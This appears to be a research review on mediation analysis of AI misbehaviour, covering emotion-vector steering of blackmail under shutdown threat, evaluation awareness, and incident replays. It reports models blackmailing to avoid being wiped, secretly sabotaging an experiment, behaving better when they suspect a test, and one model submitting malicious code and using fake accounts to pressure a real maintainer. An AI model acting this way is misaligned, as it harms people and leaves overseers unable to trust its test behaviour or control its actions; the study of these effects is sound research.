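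A reader could not reliably detect these effects from the tone of the model's reasoning. Steering away from "calm" led to cheating with outbursts in capital letters. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical.

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that steering towards either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate, so whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant does not explain the effects. Steering towards "calm" also lowered the rate, so some of its effect may come from pushing the activations in almost any direction, which could disrupt the several steps that blackmail requires. The increase under "desperate" is harder to explain this way.

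A small replication shows why researchers have to check for disruption. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* applies a direction to Gemma 3 12B in the same scenario. The direction was built from 20 pairs of sentences, and each pair describes one situation, first in a desperate way and then in a calm way.

| Steering | Blackmail | Coherent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, strength 2 | 0% | 73% |
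| Calm, strength 1 | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate, strength 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, strength 2 | 0% | 7% |
| Four random directions, strength 2 | 0% | 0% |

Strong steering towards desperation eliminated blackmail because the model mostly wrote nonsense. The reduction under mild calm steering is more convincing because all outputs remained coherent, but the experiment had no comparison with a random direction of the same strength. With 15 to 20 runs per condition, the increase from 67% to 80% could easily be due to chance.

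In the same study, a classifier could partly predict blackmail from the activations at the end of the reasoning (AUROC 0.74). The author derived a direction from this difference in activations between runs with and without blackmail. It was similar to the desperation direction (cosine similarity about 0.75), but steering along it barely changed the blackmail rate. The author steered along the two directions at different layers and on different scales, and gives only about even odds that emotion explains the difference.

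### Steering strength and the natural range

Sofroniew and colleagues state steering strengths as fractions of the average length of the activations at a given layer, and used a strength of 0.5 in the preference test. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses a similar scale because activations vary so much in length between layers and models that a fixed amount could be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. But a scale based on total length does not show how far the activations normally vary along a particular direction.

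Suppose activations have a length of 100, and their value along the "desperate" direction is 1 when Alex is safe and 6 when it faces a wipe. The threat then raises this value by 5. Steering at a strength of 0.05 also adds 5, while a strength of 0.5 adds 50, ten times as much as the threat does. If blackmail rises by 8 percentage points at 0.05 and by 50 at 0.5, the larger rise is weak evidence about how the threat works.

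Researchers can't infer the effect of weaker steering by scaling down the effect of strong steering, because the effect can change in kind as well as in size. Anthropic reports that moderate steering with the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but at high strengths the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so destroyed its leverage. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), researchers usually choose the strength by ad hoc tuning. For a mediation claim, they should instead measure how much the threat changes the vector's activation, and report the effect of steering by that amount.

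### Whether the threat acts through the vector

The steering results show that the "desperate" vector can affect blackmail. The evidence that the shutdown threat changes the vector is weaker. Anthropic describes the vector's activation rising sharply as the model reasons that only seven minutes remain and decides to blackmail Johnson. But the activation also rises earlier, when the model reads Johnson's desperate plea to a colleague to keep the affair quiet. The inbox would include that email even if nobody planned to wipe Alex. The later rise could also result from the decision itself, since writing about last-minute blackmail involves desperate language.

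Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the emotion vectors stand in for the model's representations of its situation, such as how many options remain and whether anyone is watching. People often describe such situations in emotional language, so the vectors partly overlap with these representations. Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common and vectors for negative emotions made them less common, while in another the "desperate" vector rose before reward hacking. Representations of the situation could explain both patterns.

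This objection to the label "desperation" is plausible, but the steering effect remains. If adding the vector changes behaviour, some part of that direction influences the model, whether it represents an emotion or a lack of options. Williams makes the related point that the evidence doesn't settle whether such vectors represent feelings, preferences, judgements or the role the model is playing.

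Peiris suggests checking when other internal features linked to reward hacking become active. If they become active before the "desperate" vector or at the same time, Peiris would conclude that desperation only accompanies the hack. But this timing would not rule out mediation, because a representation of the situation could become active first and then affect behaviour by raising the "desperate" vector. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to hold the vector at its lower value while leaving the representation of the situation intact.

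### How the two results fit together

Macar and colleagues found that sentences about survival have little effect on blackmail, while Sofroniew and colleagues found that a vector for desperation does affect it. The experiments tested different mediators in different models. Both results could hold in a single model if the threat raised the vector, the vector made the model more likely to plan blackmail, and remarks about survival were a by-product. The composed reasoning under "desperate" steering shows that the vector can change what a model does without obvious signs in the text. Both results could also hold if the threat acted through something else.

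A crossed experiment would help decide. In one version of the inbox, the company wipes Alex at 5 p.m. In the other, Johnson installs a routine update at 5 p.m. and Alex keeps running. Both versions include the same emails about the affair, so the opportunity for blackmail and Johnson's desperation stay the same. Researchers would run each version twice, once with the vector left free and once with it set to its level in the other version.

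| | Vector free | Vector at the other version's level |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 22% | 10% |
| No threat | 2% | 3% |

The threat raises the blackmail rate by 20 percentage points in total. Lowering the desperation vector under the threat reduces the rate from 22% to 10%, so NIE(1) is 12 points and NDE(0) is 8. Raising the vector without a threat adds 1 point, which is NIE(0). The two indirect effects differ because desperation gives the model little reason to blackmail anyone when there is nothing to prevent. Reporting only one of them would mislead readers about how much the vector matters.

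As with the persona latents, the tokens of the two versions no longer correspond once the model starts to write. Researchers could instead use the vector's average level at each stage, such as reading the emails, reasoning and writing the reply, but the result would be closer to an interventional effect than a natural one. They should also run a variant that holds the vector only while the model reads the emails. If blackmail falls just as much, the vector matters before any plan exists. If it falls only when they hold the vector throughout, they may be suppressing a consequence of the plan.

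Researchers would need about 150 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the blackmail rate from 22% to 10%. They would also have to confirm that the outputs remain coherent and repeat the test with random directions changed by the same amount. They should record how often the model remarks that the scenario is a test, because the version without a threat is less dramatic and may arouse less suspicion.

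If lowering the vector in the same runs reduces both blackmail and planning sentences in the reasoning text, the vector probably acts at least partly through planning. Transplanting reasoning text between runs with the vector lowered and runs with it unchanged would then measure how much of the vector's effect on blackmail goes through the text.

### Later Claude models

Researchers can no longer run this experiment on most recent Claude models, because those models do not blackmail in this scenario. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the article by Kutasov and colleagues, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero in this evaluation, compared with up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

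For Haiku 4.5, the result is weaker evidence of a general change. Kutasov and colleagues explain that Anthropic trained both Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training scenarios.

In experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, training on examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in such scenarios lowered the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including blackmail, only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. These results measure the total effect of training, so they do not show whether it weakened a survival motive, kept the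 "desperate" vector's activation from rising or stopped it from affecting behaviour.

Models can still act against instructions, even though blackmail has disappeared from one test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from several developers in other simulated workplaces. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it had objected to in 11 of 20 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so this figure does not estimate how often they occur in ordinary use. They are also cautious about using the models' written reasons to explain the behaviour.

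Researchers could run the crossed experiment on the early version of Sonnet 4.5 or on an open model that still blackmails. In newer Claude models, they could raise the "desperate" vector to the level the threat produced in the early version, after matching the scales of the two models' activations. If blackmail returned, training would have left the link between the vector and the behaviour at least partly intact. If blackmail did not return, they could measure whether the threat still raises the vector in the newer models.

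## Evaluation awareness and good behaviour under test

Training may have stopped newer Claude models from blackmailing people in the test scenario by giving them better values. It may also have made them better at noticing that the scenario is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test may behave worse in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model wrote so often about being in a test.

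The mediation claim is that newer models score better on safety tests partly because training made them better at noticing tests. X is the model, older (0) or newer (1), M is awareness of the test, and Y is harmful behaviour during it. Training can affect behaviour by two routes:

- Training → awareness of the test → behaviour in the test
- Training → better values, or anything else except awareness → behaviour in the test

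Improvements that depend on awareness would disappear in situations where the model suspects nothing.

There is some evidence that training changes awareness. Heidari and colleagues compared training stages of Olmo 3 32B on 1,000 questions from a test of honesty. A judge model found at least a weak sign of awareness in 0.9% of the base model's outputs, 3.4% after the first stage of fine-tuning and 6.1% in the finished reasoning version. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 0.5% to 3.7% after the first stage and ended at 3.2%. Part of the increase may be because base models rarely comment on what a user wants.

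### Splitting runs by what the model said

The weakest evidence that awareness changes behaviour comes from sorting runs by whether the model wrote that it was being tested. In their blackmail scenario, Lynch and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it said it was a test.

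All these runs used the same prompt, but their random draws differed. A hidden trait of a run could therefore affect both whether the model judges the situation to be real and whether it decides to blackmail. For instance, a run that begins with a hasty reading of the emails may be more likely both to call the situation real and to end in blackmail. The ambiguity of a request played the same role in the first section's example.

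Cornfield's argument about smoking implies that a single yes-or-no trait could explain the whole gap only if it were at least 55.1/6.5 ≈ 8.5 times as common in the runs where the model called the situation real as in the other runs. Hasty reading probably doesn't differ that much between the two groups, but an early leaning towards blackmail might, if the model tends to judge the situation in whichever way suits its plan.

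Sorting causes a further problem when researchers compare an older model with a newer one. Training changes awareness, so dropping every run that mentions a test and comparing the models on the rest selects runs by a post-treatment variable. In an invented example, half of the scenarios are crude and half are realistic. Both models behave harmfully in 40% of the crude scenarios and 10% of the realistic ones, whether or not they notice the test. The older model mentions the test in 20% of crude scenarios and the newer one in 80%. Neither mentions it in realistic scenarios.

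| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour in all runs | 25% | 25% |
| Crude scenarios among runs that don't mention a test | 44% | 17% |
| Harmful behaviour in those runs | 23% | 15% |

After runs are dropped, the newer model looks 8 points safer than the older one, although the two behave identically. The dropped runs included most of the newer model's crude scenarios, where both models behave worst.

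Researchers could instead randomly assign the model's verdict on whether the situation is real or a test. They would stop each run just before the model decides, insert a "real" or "test" verdict that it wrote in another run, and let it continue. This would measure the effect of the written verdict, but the model's activations might still reflect the signs of a test in the prompt.

### Telling a model that its target is real

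Researchers can also change the evidence the model has about its situation. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access, could break into a simulated computer network. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It referred to the people it targeted as "personas". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs. In its first account of the incident, AISI could not say how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

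*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a later replay of the situation with simulated tools and no internet access. In long tasks, a model's earlier work is often too long to keep, so a summary replaces it. The researchers edited this summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, adding up to 16 clarifications, for example that the attack would affect real people and that the maintainer was not an authorised target. They let the model continue 25 times at each of nine levels of editing, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

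After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16 edits, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. That drop shows that the summary could influence the model's actions. But the true rate without that section could be as low as 86%, and when the rate is this close to 100%, the tendency to attack can weaken without the results showing it.

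The changed answers are a manipulation check, but they don't show that the edits changed whatever guided the model's actions. A direct question can prompt a model to use facts it otherwise wouldn't. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The result also depends on the question. Most models attacked in situations where they answered that a real person would be harmed. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, answers clearly conflicted with actions in just three models.

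The change in Mythos 5's answers didn't last, either. When the researchers repeated their questions after every turn with all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence can't explain this, because a second model reviewed the tool results and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of the 25 runs, and evidence for a link in only one. Mythos 5's arguments were often poor. It frequently cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files.

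Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the model's training favoured conclusions that let it finish its task. If so, the attack influences the stated belief, and sorting runs by stated belief would confuse cause and effect. To test this, researchers could give the model the same facts about the maintainer but vary the history in the summary, describing either an attack on the maintainer already under way or work on the simulated network. If the model more often called the maintainer simulated when the summary described an attack, its earlier actions would be influencing its stated belief.

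Researchers could test the opposite direction by asking the question during the task, leaving the model's answer in its context and letting it carry on. A control group would answer an unrelated question. If Mythos 5 attacked as often after writing that a real person would be harmed as it did in the control group, the stated belief would have little influence on the attack.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents whose replays allow a simpler manipulation. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Researchers could remove that statement from a random half of the replays and leave everything else unchanged.

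### Two beliefs that can have opposite effects

The edits to the summary concerned the belief that no real person would be hurt. A model has less reason to hold back if it believes this, but more reason if it suspects that somebody is testing its conduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues measured the two beliefs separately in a larger experiment with 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 suspected an alignment test in only 2% of its reasoning texts, while the more recent Anthropic models suspected one much more often. The researchers therefore can't say whether the later models are better aligned or just better at recognising such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*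 (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the improvement.

Two results for OpenAI's models show why neither the attack rate nor a general awareness score is enough. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the reasons it gave were mainly practical obstacles, so its attack rate of zero is weak evidence about its values. GPT-6 Astra tried in 32% of runs, and in 89% of runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated. A score that combined this belief with other kinds of awareness would rate the model as highly aware, even though this belief may have made it less cautious.

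The effects of the two beliefs can also cancel out. If training made each belief 20 percentage points more common, and one lowered harmful behaviour by 30 points while the other raised it by 30, the combined indirect effect would be −6 + 6 = 0. But training would still have changed how the model behaves in tests that trigger only one of the beliefs.

### Steering towards and away from awareness

Steering changes a model's awareness of being tested without changing the prompt. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) studied three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each. A judge model marked passages in their reasoning that expressed suspicion of a test and passages that dealt only with the task. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of passage by their activations, then used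 its direction to edit the models' parameters. In QwQ, one edit raised the share of reasoning texts that mentioned an evaluation from 18% to 58%, and the other lowered it to below 1%.

They measured behaviour on 150 pairs of harmful requests, such as forging an academic transcript. One version of each request named a real university and the other an obviously invented one. The models carried out these shares of the requests:

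| Model | University | Awareness suppressed | No edit | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| | Invented | 53.0% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 | Real | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| | Invented | 68.0% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| | Invented | 15.4% | 20.8% | 40.2% |

In QwQ and Distill-Qwen, harmful compliance rose with awareness, the opposite of what the claim about test scores requires. In Qwen3, suppressing awareness roughly doubled compliance, which fits the claim, but strengthening awareness did not reduce compliance. On two other sets of prompts, where a judge model rated the answers, Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change in compliance.

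The results may be mixed because the edits changed both the model's belief that it was being tested and its belief that the request was hypothetical. In QwQ, strengthening evaluation awareness raised the share of reasoning texts that treated the request as hypothetical from 32% to 71%, and suppressing it lowered this share to 7%. Models may differ in which belief influences their answers more.

The invented universities allow a more direct test of mediation because the researchers assigned them. If the names affected compliance mainly through awareness, their effect should nearly vanish once the edit suppresses awareness. In QwQ, an invented name raised compliance by 33.5 points before the edit and by 24.2 points after it. The effect fell only from 8.8 to 6.0 points in Distill-Qwen, and it grew from 17.4 to 26.2 points in Qwen3. These remaining effects are roughly controlled direct effects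 at a low level of awareness. Either most of the names' influence does not pass through awareness, or the edit removed the models' remarks about tests without removing their recognition that they were being tested.

### Awareness, caution and recognition of harm

A direction that researchers label "awareness" may also represent other things. In several of Abdelnabi and Salem's examples, the same passage contains both a suspicion of being tested and a decision to refuse. The "aware" and "unaware" passages also came from different requests. Qwen3 carried out 14.5% of the requests behind the "aware" passages and 46.1% of those behind the "unaware" ones, which the researchers think were less harmful. The direction may therefore partly represent how harmful a request is. If so, suppressing it could make Qwen3 comply by preventing the model from detecting the harm.

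This explanation works less well for the other two models. If the direction mainly carried caution or recognition of harm, strengthening it should have made them refuse more often, but they complied more. Another possibility is that the edits disrupted Qwen3, since those that suppressed awareness could be up to five times as strong as those that increased it. Equally large edits along random directions would show how much of the change in compliance comes from disruption.

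Training pairs that contain the same request with and without signs of a test would reduce the problem. The set should also include harmless requests, so that the direction can't track harmfulness. Researchers could then steer the model against the direction on requests where nothing suggests a test. If this also made the model more compliant, the direction would have to affect something other than test awareness.

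Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model, comes closer to the claim about training. Internal representations related to fake or suspicious content grew stronger during training. Suppressing them increased misaligned behaviour in some tests, though such behaviour generally remained no more common than in earlier Claude models. This suggests that awareness explains only part of the improvement. However, a model also needs to recognise such content to avoid helping with fraud. If it no longer notices that an invoice is forged, it may pay it, whether or not it suspects a test. The suppression also didn't return awareness to its level in an earlier model, so the increase in misaligned behaviour is not an estimate of training's indirect effect through awareness.

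### A model built with a known answer

Researchers can check a steering method on a model organism, which is a model whose mediator they know because they built it in. Hua and colleagues, in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), trained a model to add type hints, which state the kind of data each variable holds, to its Python code during tests but not in ordinary use. They first trained it on documents that described this habit and named a cue that always indicated a test. They then rewarded type hints in test settings.

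The researchers computed a steering vector from the original model, before the additional training, using 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. Adding the vector made the trained model write code as it would in ordinary use, even when the evaluation cue was present. Because the vector came from the original model, it could not reflect any link to type hints learned in the additional training. The result is good evidence that steering can reveal how such a model behaves outside tests.

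But type hints are harmless, so this experiment can't show whether the vector also weakens caution. To test that, researchers could train two more model organisms that notice tests equally often, one that refuses harmful requests only when it notices a test and one that always refuses them. Suppressing awareness should make the first model comply and leave the second unchanged. If the second also began to comply, the method would exaggerate the role of awareness in real models.

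A vector that works in one model may not represent awareness in another. Heidari and colleagues used the same 16 pairs to compute a direction in each of six models. At its best layer, each direction distinguished prompts in an honesty test from real users' conversations with an AUROC above 0.7, but the two also differ in subject and style. The directions barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to write about a test. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and random directions did better in four of the six.

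### Awareness that the model doesn't state

Most studies measure awareness by what a model writes, which can miss a great deal. In the security challenges, Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in 2% of its reasoning texts, but when researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test in 45% of cases. Neither figure is an exact measure of awareness during the task. The question may have prompted the model to work out a purpose it had not considered, and the reasoning text may omit something that influenced its actions.

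Suppose an older model recognises a test in 40% of runs and a newer one in 80%. Both behave harmfully in 10% of the runs in which they recognise the test and in 30% of the others. Harmful behaviour then falls from 22% of runs to 14%, and the increase in awareness explains the entire drop. Suppose also that each model mentions the test in only one in ten of the runs in which it recognises the test.

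| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that mention a test | 4% | 8% |
| Harmful behaviour in those runs | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful behaviour in all other runs | 22.5% | 14.3% |

With stated awareness as the mediator, the mediation formula gives

NIE(0) = 10 × (0.08 − 0.04) + 22.5 × (0.92 − 0.96) = −0.5 points

and attributes the other 7.5 points of the 8-point gain to the direct route. A reader would conclude that training had improved the model's values, although it had only taught the model to recognise tests.

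Training can also change how often a model mentions that it has recognised a test. If the older model in this example mentioned one in four of the tests it recognised, and the newer one mentioned one in 20, stated awareness would fall from 10% to 4% while actual awareness doubled. The estimated indirect effect would have the wrong sign.

Steering experiments also can't detect much of a decrease in stated awareness when models rarely state it. In the study by Heidari and colleagues, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs received the lowest score on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average for Olmo 3 32B was about 0.06. Steering towards evaluation raised this average by up to about 0.2. Steering in the opposite direction produced no consistent decrease, but the average could fall by no more than 0.06, so this result doesn't show that steering failed to reduce awareness. The researchers also didn't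 measure whether the models behaved less safely, which the claim about test scores requires.

### Estimating how much of a training gain depends on awareness

Separately built models differ in size, data and many other ways, so it is best to compare one model before and after a single stage of safety training. Researchers would run both versions on the same scenarios. They would also run each version with its awareness held at the level found in the other version on the same text, as in the proposed test for persona latents. The rates of harmful behaviour might be:

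| | Awareness at the level before training | Awareness at the level after training |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 40% | 25% |
| Model after training | 15% | 5% |

Training lowers harmful behaviour by 35 points in total. Raising awareness in the earlier version lowers it by 15 points, so NIE(0) is −15. Returning awareness to its earlier level in the trained version raises harmful behaviour from 5% to 15%, so NIE(1) is −10. Awareness accounts for 10 or 15 of the 35 points, depending on whether its effect is measured in the trained or the earlier version. The researchers would have to separate the model's suspicion of a test from its belief that the consequences are unreal. They would also have to check that the intervention leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, for instance by asking it to rate how harmful actions are in situations that don't resemble tests.

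A developer may care more about the controlled direct effect with no awareness, which is how much training reduces harmful behaviour when neither the trained nor the untrained model suspects a test. Researchers can estimate this effect without steering if their tests are sufficiently realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup whose runs none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. If training improved behaviour as much in such tests as in obvious ones, awareness would probably contribute little to the improvement. Ordinary use nearly but not fully meets the no-awareness condition. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic showed awareness of a simulation.

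Realistic and obvious tests should differ only in their signs of being tests. A crude scenario may also offer an easier opportunity for harm, so comparing two unrelated sets of scenarios would not isolate the effect of awareness. Researchers could start with realistic scenarios and add giveaways, such as placeholder names or web addresses ending in "example", to a random half of the runs. Human raters who don't know the purpose of the study could check that the scenarios with and without giveaways offer the same opportunity for harm, and that the harm would be the same if the scenarios were real. Researchers would then measure how much the giveaways raise awareness in each version of the model, using its answers to questions after the task as well as its reasoning text.

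Researchers might also be able to split the training itself. One copy of the model would learn only to distinguish test material from ordinary text, a second would learn only from examples of good conduct, a third would receive both kinds of training and a fourth neither. Comparing the four copies would give separable effects, provided that each kind of training affects behaviour by only one route. That condition could easily fail for the examples of good conduct. If many of them resemble safety tests, examples meant to improve the model's values may also teach it to recognise tests. Researchers would therefore have to measure awareness in the second copy and, if it had increased, rewrite the examples to look like ordinary use.
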